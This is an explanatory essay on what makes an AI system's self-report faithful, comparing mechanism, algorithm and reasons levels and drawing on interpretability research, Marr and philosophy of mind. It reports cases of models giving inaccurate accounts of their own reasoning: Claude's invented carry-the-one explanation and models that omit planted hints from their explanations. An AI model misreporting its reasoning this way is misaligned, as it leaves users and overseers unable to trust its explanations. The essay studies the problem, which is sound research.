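# Which Level of Explanation Makes an AI System's Self-Report Faithful

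## What a faithful self-report is supposed to be

A self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own states, procedure or reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce self-reports when a user asks why they gave an answer. People use these replies to debug software, to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones and to decide whether to trust a result. Researchers call a self-report faithful when it is accurate about how the system reached its output. But people can describe the same process as the working of components, as a series of steps or as acting on reasons, and a report can be accurate under one description and wrong under another.

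### Two accounts of one sum

An example from the AI company Anthropic shows the difficulty. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, using about 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer.

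The trace splits into two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which works like a memorised entry in the one-digit addition table and yields a sum ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

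Interventions on the model support this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. The match is not exact, since suppressing the 9 produced 91, where the same logic predicts 92. The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one text, the model had to supply the year of a journal volume, and replacing the 6 + 9 feature with a 9 + 9 feature changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998.

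The researchers then had the model give the sum in one word and asked how it got there. The model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method children learn at school, but nothing in the trace corresponds to a carried 1. The researchers also traced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features behind it, so the mismatch does not come from comparing two different prompts. These findings still call for some caution, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model does.

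The reply is false if it is read as a claim about the model's circuits, the groups of connected features that perform the computation. For that claim to be true, some component must have represented a carried 1 and passed it to whatever determined the tens digit, and the trace contains no such component. A reader who knows nothing about circuits would more likely read the reply as a claim that the model followed a procedure, adding the ones, then carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This claim is weaker, since many different circuits could implement that procedure, but it is still mostly wrong. The model did combine 6 and 9 to get a 5, but it did not go on from there to the tens.

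A schoolteacher who asks "how did you get that?" often wants a demonstration that 95 is right. The model's reply is a flawless demonstration, but it is about numbers and would be just as true if the model had guessed. To make it a report about the model, one has to add that the model gave 95 because of the considerations in the reply, and that claim needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies for mental arithmetic. That conclusion assumes the question was about the strategy.

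### What a model does when it explains itself

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation) and outputs one more token. To write a whole sentence, it appends each new token to its input and runs again. In each run, called a forward pass, the text goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token position. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while other layers process each position separately. The features in Anthropic's trace stand for patterns in these activations.

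Claude had to answer in one word, so it added 36 and 59 without any written working. Models often do write out working before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. The model can use this text to reach its answer because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. An after-the-fact explanation is written after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by the causal links between the question, the written intermediate step and the solution. Call the question e₁ and the step e₂. Let f₂ map the step to the solution, and let f map the question directly to the solution. A model reasons stepwise if its solution is f₂(e₂) for every question and every step, including wrong steps. It skips the step if its solution is f(e₁) whatever e₂ is. Both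 kinds of model produce the same text when the written step is correct, so one can tell them apart only by altering the step.

Anthropic found something like both kinds in Claude. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Even a chain of thought that the model uses may describe only part of its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of √144. A model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a root-finding procedure and match the problem to similar ones from training, then write down a single line of reasoning.

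Sarkar (2024) raises a deeper doubt about after-the-fact explanations in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that generating an explanation is simply another execution of the model. The model, Sarkar says, has no access to the parameters or activations behind its first output, so its explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Sarkar is right that the explanation is a new computation and not a recording of the earlier one, but the claim about access goes too far. Models cache intermediate results from earlier tokens, and attention layers read from that cache in every later pass. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that this makes earlier activations directly available to whatever the model computes next, including an explanation.

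Eftekharizadeh (2026) observes in *What Would Falsify It?* that even if the causes of a model's answer are available to the computation that produces its self-report, nothing guarantees that this computation uses them. The model could work back from the answer alone to a plausible story. A hint test plants a cue known to change the answer and checks whether the model mentions it. Even then, the transcript can't establish whether the self-report used the causes of the answer, because a model may draw on a cause without naming it.

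There is a specific reason to expect a model's explanation of its own arithmetic to be a made-up story. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the one. It learned to do sums separately, as training shaped whatever internal circuits gave the right number. Lindsey and colleagues see no reason why the explanation should match the method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can sound introspective without examining its internal states. The paper also finds that current models can detect some of their own internal states to a limited extent, so dismissing all self-reports is as hard to defend as trusting them all.

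### The standard definition

The usual vocabulary for this is older than today's chatbots. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) appeared when explanations of language software were often heat maps over the input words, or texts from a separate component trained on human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers conflated plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the "true reasoning process of the model".

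Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and they would make better decisions even though every map misrepresented what the model had relied on. The worst case may be a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone able to see that the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need it.

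Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied both notions to what language models write about themselves. They define a self-report as plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning. Claude's account of 36 + 59 is highly plausible by this definition, mainly because it describes the way its readers add. The definition of faithfulness has barely changed since 2020, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use essentially the same one in *From Plausible to Actionable*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does too, and adds that researchers can test for faithfulness only by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models.

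That disagreement is partly about measurement and partly about the definition itself, which works only if a model has a single reasoning process for an explanation to match. For 36 + 59, that process could be the full pattern of activations or the two-path procedure of estimating the sum and finding the last digit. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes could be compared, but they leave the question open. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and would fail a strict standard. This is sensible, but measuring how close an explanation comes still requires deciding which process to compare it with. The reply about carrying the one is more accurate as a description of the steps Claude took (it got the 6 and the 9 right) than as a description of Claude's circuits.

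### Same answers, same reasoning?

Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions they found in existing tests instead of giving an answer, and left later writers to judge whether those assumptions hold. The most relevant one here is what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

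Simple arithmetic shows that two systems can give the same answers without reasoning the same way, so half of the assumption is false. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) contrasts a rulebook that lists every sum with its answer and one that gives rules for combining digits and carrying. The two can agree on every answer over any finite range of numbers, but "I carried the one" is true only of the second.

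This can happen without a contrived rulebook. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 makes 1, but the networks learned to add on a 59-hour clock. Networks of both main designs learned to place the numbers around a circle. Those with ordinary attention layers then added the two angles, as the hand of a clock does. Those with attention held constant averaged the two points and determined which pair of opposite "pizza slices" the midpoint fell in.

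The score a network assigns to each candidate answer c, given inputs a and b, depends on which algorithm it uses. With the Clock, the score follows cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The Pizza adds a factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks the score when a and b lie nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. In the network with constant attention, once the researchers had isolated single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

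A defender of the model assumption could reply that the scores are predictions too, so these two networks do not make the same predictions. That reply may work for the Pizza, but it fails for the lookup table, which can store scores as easily as answers. Under the test that follows from the assumption, a method would also count as unfaithful for correctly reporting angle-adding in one network and averaging in the other, provided the two networks gave the same answers.

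Models can also reach the same answer for different reasons, and this difference can be described without mentioning circuits. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses models altered to reach one answer from different facts. Suppose one model is altered to encode that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both answer no, but "because Rihanna is a lawyer" is a faithful explanation only from the second. The other half of the assumption, that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, also has a problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a single language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs.

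Clock and Pizza have since turned out to have more in common than it seemed. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, both networks are built from neurons that each respond to a limited set of candidate answers, and the overlap of many such sets picks out the sum. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On this account, the two networks carry out the same abstract algorithm with different circuits, much as one search procedure can run on a linked list or a queue. Whether they reason alike therefore depends on the level of explanation.

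Even if we look only at a model's internals, we still have to choose the terms in which to describe them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized language models and described numbers laid out along a helix, which the models manipulate using a version of the Clock algorithm. Anthropic's description in terms of rough sizes and last digits is very different, though the models differ too.

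Attempts to make the 2020 definition precise have diverged. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal mechanisms step by step. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Claude's reply about carrying the one lacks explanatory faithfulness. It could do fairly well on prediction, since an observer who believes it will expect correct sums, and will be right as long as Claude adds correctly.

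There are three views of which level of explanation a self-report must get right to be faithful. On the first, it must be an accurate *mechanism report*, which describes the features, activations or circuits that produced the output. On the second, it must be an accurate *algorithm report*, which describes the steps and representations that led from input to output, whatever circuits carried them out. On the third, it must be an accurate *reasons report*, which describes the considerations on which the system acted, as one would when explaining the conduct of a whole agent rather than the workings of its parts.

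## Levels of explanation and the personal level

A single "why" question can have several correct answers. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, use the example of a bushfire. Either a lightning strike or a discarded match probably started it, so arguing for the match means arguing against the lightning. Blaming climate change does not count against the lightning, because it explains the same fire at the level of climate instead of weather. Robertson and Wilson therefore treat a level of explanation as a class of answers to explanatory questions, where answers within a level tend to exclude each other but need not exclude answers at other levels.

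This gives a rough test for self-reports. "I carried the 1" competes with "I estimated the sum and looked up the last digit" because both are claims about the steps Claude took to add 36 and 59. Neither competes with a list of the features active at the time. Robertson and Wilson also leave open whether every question has a correct answer at every level. When a model recites the alphabet, some circuit produces each letter, but the model may not have chosen Q after P on the basis of any consideration. If so, any reasons report about that choice would be false.

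### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels for minds and computers comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that recordings from single nerve cells described what the cells did without explaining it. If we found a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother, we still would not know why it was there or how to build one out of other cells. Marr posed three questions about any machine that processes information and worked through them for a supermarket cash register.

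An explanation at the *computational* level states what the register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition, but stating exactly what a system computes can be harder than it looks. The conditions rule out multiplication, yet clock arithmetic also meets all of them. A register that added on a 59-hour clock would charge $1 for two $30 items.

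The level of *representation and algorithm* describes how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from prices to a total. With ordinary numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Binary numerals would need a different procedure, and Roman numerals would make multiplication difficult. The level of *implementation* describes what physically carries out the procedure. A register uses wires and transistors, but a child adding from right to left on paper may be using the same algorithm. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

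Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, so that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. But an explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth has to mention that the drawing fits two different cubes. Similarly, early chatbots often miscounted the letters in a word largely because of how the text was represented, with each token standing for a whole chunk of text without showing its spelling.

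For a language model as a whole, the computational level covers the mapping from a text to the probabilities of the next token, and the reasons why training favoured that mapping. For a narrower task, such as working out a sum, it covers addition. The middle level is harder to describe. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that anyone can call the lists of numbers inside a network its representations and the forward pass its algorithm. That description fits every such network, so it doesn't explain how a particular one works. To explain that, researchers must find out what the numbers represent and what the network does with them.

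Some researchers have avoided this difficulty by applying Marr's levels to training instead. For a game-playing network, the computational level is the goal of maximizing reward, and the algorithmic level is the learning rule. Davies and Khakzar consider this useful for design decisions but irrelevant to understanding the trained network. It is also irrelevant to most self-reports, since a user who asks a model why it gave an answer rarely wants to know about the learning rule.

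### Circuits or chips

The physical level of a cash register is obvious, but in a neural network two very different things lie below the algorithm: the circuits, in which learned numbers called weights set how strongly one part affects another, and the chips on which the network runs. Davies and Khakzar speak of implementation in "a physical or software medium", which covers both. Some writers on machine learning put a network's architecture at the level of implementation, while others put it with the algorithm and keep implementation for the software and the chips.

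Marr separated algorithms from hardware because one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware. By that standard, circuits belong above chips, since a company can move a model to another make of chip and keep its weights, features and circuits. But circuits also belong below the algorithm, because different circuits for clock arithmetic carry out the same abstract algorithm, according to McCracken and colleagues. A network therefore seems to need at least four levels. An earlier version of Marr's scheme had four, including a level for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the electronic components and the algorithm. A network's circuits would fit well there. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, thinks the threefold division is misleading, though it had become commonplace in cognitive science.

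Mechanism reports can leave out the chips. The same chips could have produced a different answer, so they rarely help explain why a model gave the answer it did.

### Between what and how

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between what a system computes and how it computes it. An explanation at this level states which information the system draws on without giving its algorithm. Suppose three shop assistants convert prices from dollars to euros. One multiplies by the exchange rate, another divides by the inverse rate, and the third reads the answer off a chart someone else prepared. All three give the same prices. The two who calculate use different algorithms but draw on the same information, the exchange rate, which the chart reader may not know.

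Many questions about AI systems are of this kind. Someone who asks whether a bank's model turned down an applicant because of missed payments or because of a postcode wants to know what information the model used, and may not care how it combined the numbers. A hint test also works at this level, since a model can pass by naming the cue without describing how the cue affected its answer.

An algorithm report makes a stronger claim. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories of a process weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strongly equivalent theories produce the same outputs and also agree on how the system gets there, including the cognitive states it passes through and the rules that take it from one state to the next. By this standard, a rulebook that lists every sum is only weakly equivalent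 to one that gives rules for carrying. An accurate algorithm report describes a procedure strongly equivalent to the system's own.

Pylyshyn argues that psychologists already care about the difference. Two theories might both correctly predict how long people take to do a series of tasks, one using an equation and the other using the number of operations the person has to perform. Psychologists would prefer the second because they want to know how people arrive at the response.

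The claim that a system follows a rule is also ambiguous, and Pylyshyn distinguishes several versions of it. The weakest is that the rule predicts what the system does, which is true of planets and the laws of motion. A stronger version is that each rule corresponds to something inside the system. In that case, a set of 40 rules and a set of 30 that predict the same behaviour would describe physically different systems. The strongest is that even the symbols in the rule correspond to distinct properties of the system, and Pylyshyn calls a rule explicitly encoded only in this case. Human vision, for example, works as though light usually came from above, but the visual system is not thought to contain a statement of that assumption.

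Language models can have rules of both sorts. A company may write "do not give legal advice" into the instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation, or it may train the model until it stops giving legal advice. If the trained model reports that it followed a rule, the report may be true only in the sense that planets follow rules, which is that the rules describe their behavior. A model with the written instruction did receive the rule, but it might have declined to give legal advice without it.

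Researchers disagree about how well behavioural evidence can distinguish weakly equivalent procedures. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the evidence cognitive scientists use, such as processing times and verbal reports, cannot decide between competing models of human thought unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, psychologists would have to work closely with brain researchers. Marr had more faith in behaviour, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded from such evidence that the brain did not use their first algorithm for depth perception. With language models, researchers can test behaviour and also record and alter activations, but they still have to work out which patterns of activation correspond to which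 step of a procedure.

### Persons and their parts

A system can be described at all three of Marr's levels without having reasons. The "why" in his computational level is about why a function suits a task. A cash register adds because shops need totals, but it has no reason of its own for adding. Mechanism, algorithm and reasons reports therefore don't correspond one to one with Marr's three levels.

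Discussions of reasons usually start from a distinction Daniel Dennett introduced in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Personal-level explanations are about what a whole person does, thinks and wants, while subpersonal explanations are about brains and events in the nervous system. Rupert's *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* gives an everyday personal-level explanation, that Sarah went to the kitchen because she wanted a sandwich and believed the ingredients were there. Marr's theory of vision is a standard example of a subpersonal explanation. It begins with cells that respond to sharp changes in the light falling on the retina, and Sarah could not have discovered those cells by introspection.

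Many cognitive scientists treat personal and subpersonal explanation as two levels within one science. They say both that a person recognises a face and that a region of the person's brain recognises faces. Some philosophers object that only a whole living creature can recognise anything. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, so it is worth extending those words to them.

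Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell take the distinction to be between two kinds of explanation, only one of which gives reasons. In passages that Rupert quotes in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Hornsby writes that a personal-level explanation makes someone "intelligible as rationally motivated", and McDowell writes that it shows things to be as they rationally ought to be, or nearly so. An account of nerve cells does neither, because it describes only what happens, not what ought to happen. McDowell does not think the two kinds compete. But on this reading, a complete trace of a model's circuits would still leave open whether the model had a reason for its answer, because the trace would not show that one step justifies another.

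This raises what the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez calls the interface problem. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako, 2025) presents it as the problem of how everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires relate to lower-level ones, such as those in terms of neurons. The four main answers would have different implications for a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

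One answer is to break an ability down into simpler ones until each is simple enough for neurons to carry out. In the model, one part might recognise the tower, another might retrieve the city and another might pass the city on to the output. Another answer, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that the inner workings mirror the thoughts. The model would then have an internal state with components for the tower, for Paris and for being located in a place, and it would make inferences by operating on such states. Others look for beliefs in the broad patterns that emerge from lower-level activity, with no layer of functions or symbols in between. Philosophers in the tradition of McDowell and Hornsby expect no scientific solution, because they doubt that laws or mechanisms can capture what it is to have a reason.

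### The case against a personal level

Robert Rupert thinks the problem rests on a mistake, because there is no personal level. He collects twelve supposed marks of it from the literature, including consciousness, rationality and belonging to the whole person, and asks why a list of special properties should add up to a level. Statues and train cars differ in many ways, but nobody concludes that reality has a statue level and a train-car level.

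Rupert's main argument is that cognitive scientists build models to account for data, such as reaction times, brain images and what subjects say. He opposes the view that common sense or introspection first establishes that people perceive, reason and know languages, and that scientists then look for the machinery responsible. He reports finding no case in which cognitive scientists gave up a better model of the data for a worse one because the worse one agreed with armchair claims about persons. Their best models often combine conscious and unconscious states, or beliefs and mere associations, without sorting them into levels. Scientists may get an idea for an experiment from talk of personal abilities, but they can't use such talk to refute a model.

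Rupert's view leaves room for beliefs, desires and consciousness, all of which may appear in the best models, but he denies that they are insulated from everything else in those models. Philosophers have often set aside scientific findings as "merely subpersonal" and therefore irrelevant to questions about the mind, and he wants them to stop. Rupert admits that a determined opponent of naturalism can dismiss his argument. McDowell could also reply that a science of data can never tell us what counts as a good reason, and Rupert's survey of scientific practice does not answer that objection.

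On Rupert's view, a reasons report can be true without a personal level, provided that the states it mentions are among the causes of the output. It also follows that no one can protect the report from evidence about the model's internals by saying that it belongs to another level. Rupert is also suspicious of arguments that rely on personal pronouns, such as "*I* see the tree, my visual cortex doesn't". Grammar is a poor guide because "cells in Joe's visual system are firing" can be turned into a statement about Joe by saying that he is in the state of having those cells fire. Chatbots write "I" fluently, but that alone doesn't show whether there is a subject whose reasons they could be giving.

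### How the two distinctions cross

Bermúdez and Jurjako disagree about whether the interface problem can be solved by putting the personal level at the top of Marr's scheme, with beliefs and desires setting the task and the lower levels carrying it out. Bermúdez thinks it can't, because the scheme suits specialised parts of the mind, such as early vision, which have one clear task, and the mind as a whole has no task definite enough to yield an algorithm. Jurjako answers that although Marr's own theory was about a part, Marr's three questions make sense for whole people too. For example, one can ask them about the inference of someone who sees sunshine, hears rain and concludes that it is sunny and raining at once.

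| Marr's question | A person reasoning about the weather | The same person's visual system |
|---|---|---|
| What does it compute, and why? | New conclusions from existing beliefs | Objects in space from a flat image |
| By what representations and steps? | Perhaps rules of probability, or of a logic that allows exceptions | Finding edges, then shapes, then comparing these with memory |
| What carries it out? | The brain circuits used in reasoning | The retina and visual areas of the brain |

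The table's rows are Marr's levels, and its columns distinguish a person from a part. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) similarly separate Marr's levels, which are perspectives on one mechanism, from levels of organisation, where a whole stands above its parts. Jurjako goes further and tries to state the task of the whole mind. He borrows a theory that organisms stay alive by avoiding states that would be surprising for their kind, as being out of water would be for a fish. That theory is contested, but the table does not depend on it, because one can analyse a single inference without knowing what minds are for.

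An explanation of a whole system is not necessarily a personal-level explanation, since we can explain what a whole cash register does and a cash register is not a person. A personal-level explanation can also describe an algorithm. A child who says "I carried the 1" after doing a sum on paper is describing both a step in a procedure and something the child did. Claude gave the sum in one word, so any carrying would have had to happen among its parts. If it had written out the sum first, carrying the 1 would have been something it visibly did, and the only question would be whether the answer depended on that step.

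### What the personal level could be for a language model

Some philosophers reserve "person" for rational, reflective agents who can be held responsible for what they do. On that view, infants and animals have no personal level, and current language models probably have none either. Most cognitive scientists use the term more loosely, for an individual system as opposed to its parts, and are willing to attribute a personality to a rat. But even on the looser view, we need a test for which of a model's many internal states belong to the model itself.

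Awareness is a poor test of whether a state belongs to the personal level, even for people. Most adults believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", though few could state the rule. The test is worse for language models, since nobody knows whether they are conscious. Whether the model can report the state is also a poor test, because the self-report would then determine which states it had to cover. Any influence the model failed to report would no longer count as the model's, so leaving it out could never make a reasons report incomplete.

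A better test is how well a state fits into the rest of a system's behaviour. A person who believes that oranges are not green will leave them in the bowl when asked for green fruit. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment that can serve as such a test. Researchers altered GPT-J, an early open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then gave advice consistent with this, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But when they prompted it with the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not supply "the Eiffel Tower". The altered fact guided only some of the model's behaviour, so on this test the model partly believed it. An artificial edit to an old model is weak evidence about the beliefs that today's models acquire in training, but it shows that a state can fit into a system's behaviour to different degrees.

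Whether a self-report counts as accurate can depend on the test for which states belong to the person. Some people sincerely defend equality and still sort faces by racial stereotype. On an awareness test, a state is personal only if the person can be aware of it, so the bias is a fact about a part of them. On an integration test, it is enough that the state guides behaviour, so the bias is theirs. A similar question arises when a model changes its answer because of a planted hint, then explains the answer by the merits of the case. On the awareness test, its report of its reasons may be accurate, with the hint merely a cause of the answer. On the integration test, the hint may be one of the model's own considerations, which the report omits.

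The "I" in a self-report could refer to the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation; to one conversation, with its own text and activations; or to the character the network plays, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode the occurrent ones. This makes the network a suitable referent for "I" in claims about what a model generally believes, and the conversation a suitable one in claims about why it gave a particular answer.

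The network is a poor candidate for a single rational agent because, given the right prompts, it will write as a flat-earther in one conversation and as an astronomer in another. The assistant character is far more consistent, which is why people find it natural to ask about its reasons. But a character's reasons may explain nothing about how the text came to exist. Sherlock Holmes suspects the butler because of the mud on his boots, while Conan Doyle wrote the scene because the plot required it. A report of reasons that is true only of the assistant character could likewise fail to explain what produced the answer. For explaining a single answer, the conversation seems the best choice, since the activations that led to the answer occurred there and researchers can examine them.

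### Logging thoughts

Chalmers offers a way to ask about a model's beliefs and goals without first settling whether it is a person. He defines interpretability as explaining what AI systems do in terms humans can understand, and divides the study of their internals by what researchers are looking for. *Algorithmic* interpretability is the search for the procedures a system carries out. *Representational* interpretability is the search for internal states that stand for things in the world. It is *conceptual* when researchers look for concepts, such as "cat" or "election", and *propositional* when they look for attitudes to whole propositions, such as the belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Algorithms and representations share Marr's middle level, so Chalmers is mostly subdividing the level where Davies and Khakzar thought interpretation was needed.

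Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough for safety. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude toward a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. A system that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

Beliefs and desires normally require a mind, and it is controversial whether AI systems have one. Chalmers therefore widens the category to "generalized propositional attitudes". A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal that it reach 70, without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense. This lets us attribute such attitudes to AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. But if even a thermostat has goals in this sense, a language model's having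 them does not show that it acts for reasons as Sarah does.

Researchers have two main kinds of evidence for what an internal state represents: what causes it, and what happens when they change it. One group trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. The probe could tell whether a given square held a black piece. When researchers altered the activations to indicate a white piece there, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Chalmers considers the two results together stronger evidence than the probe alone, because a network can contain information it never uses.

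Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which an outside system would use the facts about a model's computation to list the model's attitudes over time. A toy log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this. Most probes can check only for propositions that researchers chose in advance, but a log would also have to include ones nobody expected. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

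He also describes two extensions of the log. *Reason logging* would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it. *Mechanism logging* would record which internal mechanisms were responsible for it. Reason logging treats a reason as a kind of cause, which Rupert could accept, but Hornsby and McDowell would think this leaves out too much of what a reason is. The two extensions also distinguish two ways in which a self-report can be wrong. If a chess model reports that it moved its queen because the move would win, the report is right about the reason as long as that judgement helped to form the goal of making the move, even if it is completely wrong about which activations encoded the judgement.

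## Reports of internal mechanisms

On the strictest view of faithfulness, a self-report must describe the internal components that produced the output. Even a correct account of the steps Claude used to add 36 and 59 would fail this test if it mentioned no feature or circuit.

### The argument for the strict view

The argument has three premises. The first is that a faithful report is, by definition, accurate about how the system reached its output. The second is that a language model reaches its outputs only through its components, since nothing else affects the probabilities of the next token. The third is that a description without components fits many different processes. For example, "I added the two numbers" is true of a network that adds angles and of one that averages points, so a reader can't tell which process took place. The conclusion is that only a description of the components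 explains how this system reached this output.

Supporters can add that claims about components are easy to test. Researchers can suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't depend on human judgement of the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

The argument wrongly assumes that a report that leaves out detail fails to say how something happened. A witness's statement that a suspect left town by train can be true and tell the police how the suspect left, even though many journeys fit it. The argument also proves too much, because a list of active features fits many patterns of voltage in the chips, so a faithful report would have to describe voltages. A supporter can answer that the voltages make no difference to the output as long as the features stay the same. But this answer relies on proportionality, the requirement that a stated cause contain enough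 detail to account for the effect and no more, and proportionality may justify leaving out the features too.

### Training models to describe their own computations

The strict view would be of little practical use if no model could meet its standard. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to meet it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) several open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion weights each. For training, they used tens of thousands of examples of three kinds of explanation, taken from the results of interpretability experiments.

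A *feature description* states what sort of input makes a feature active. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations, and its strength at a token is the dot product of v with the activation h at that token. If a feature is strong on Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". The correct answers were machine-written labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. A judge model compared each new description with the label. As a second check, a simulator model predicted from the description alone where the feature would be active, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the feature's real strength.

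*Activation patching* tests whether a component affects a given output. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model answers France. The researchers run the model on "Rome is the capital of", copy its activations at one token and one block of layers into the Paris run, and see whether the answer becomes Italy. The model being trained has to state whether the answer changes and, if so, to what.

*Input ablation* removes part of the text. The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and trained the model to state whether its answer would change without the hint and what the new answer would be.

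In the table, scores for feature descriptions are the judge's ratings out of 100. The other scores are percentages of fully correct explanations.

| Explanation | Model explained | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

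Training helps, but not all of these reports qualify under the strict view. An input-ablation report is about the text the model received and mentions no component. A feature description mentions a component, but it covers what the feature responds to in general, not what it did in producing a particular answer. Only the patching reports connect particular components to a particular output, and even the trained Qwen got more than a third of them wrong. It also didn't rely much on the activation. A version that Li and colleagues trained without access to the activation still got 59.9 percent right, so the sentence and the location of the swap were enough for most of Qwen's correct answers.

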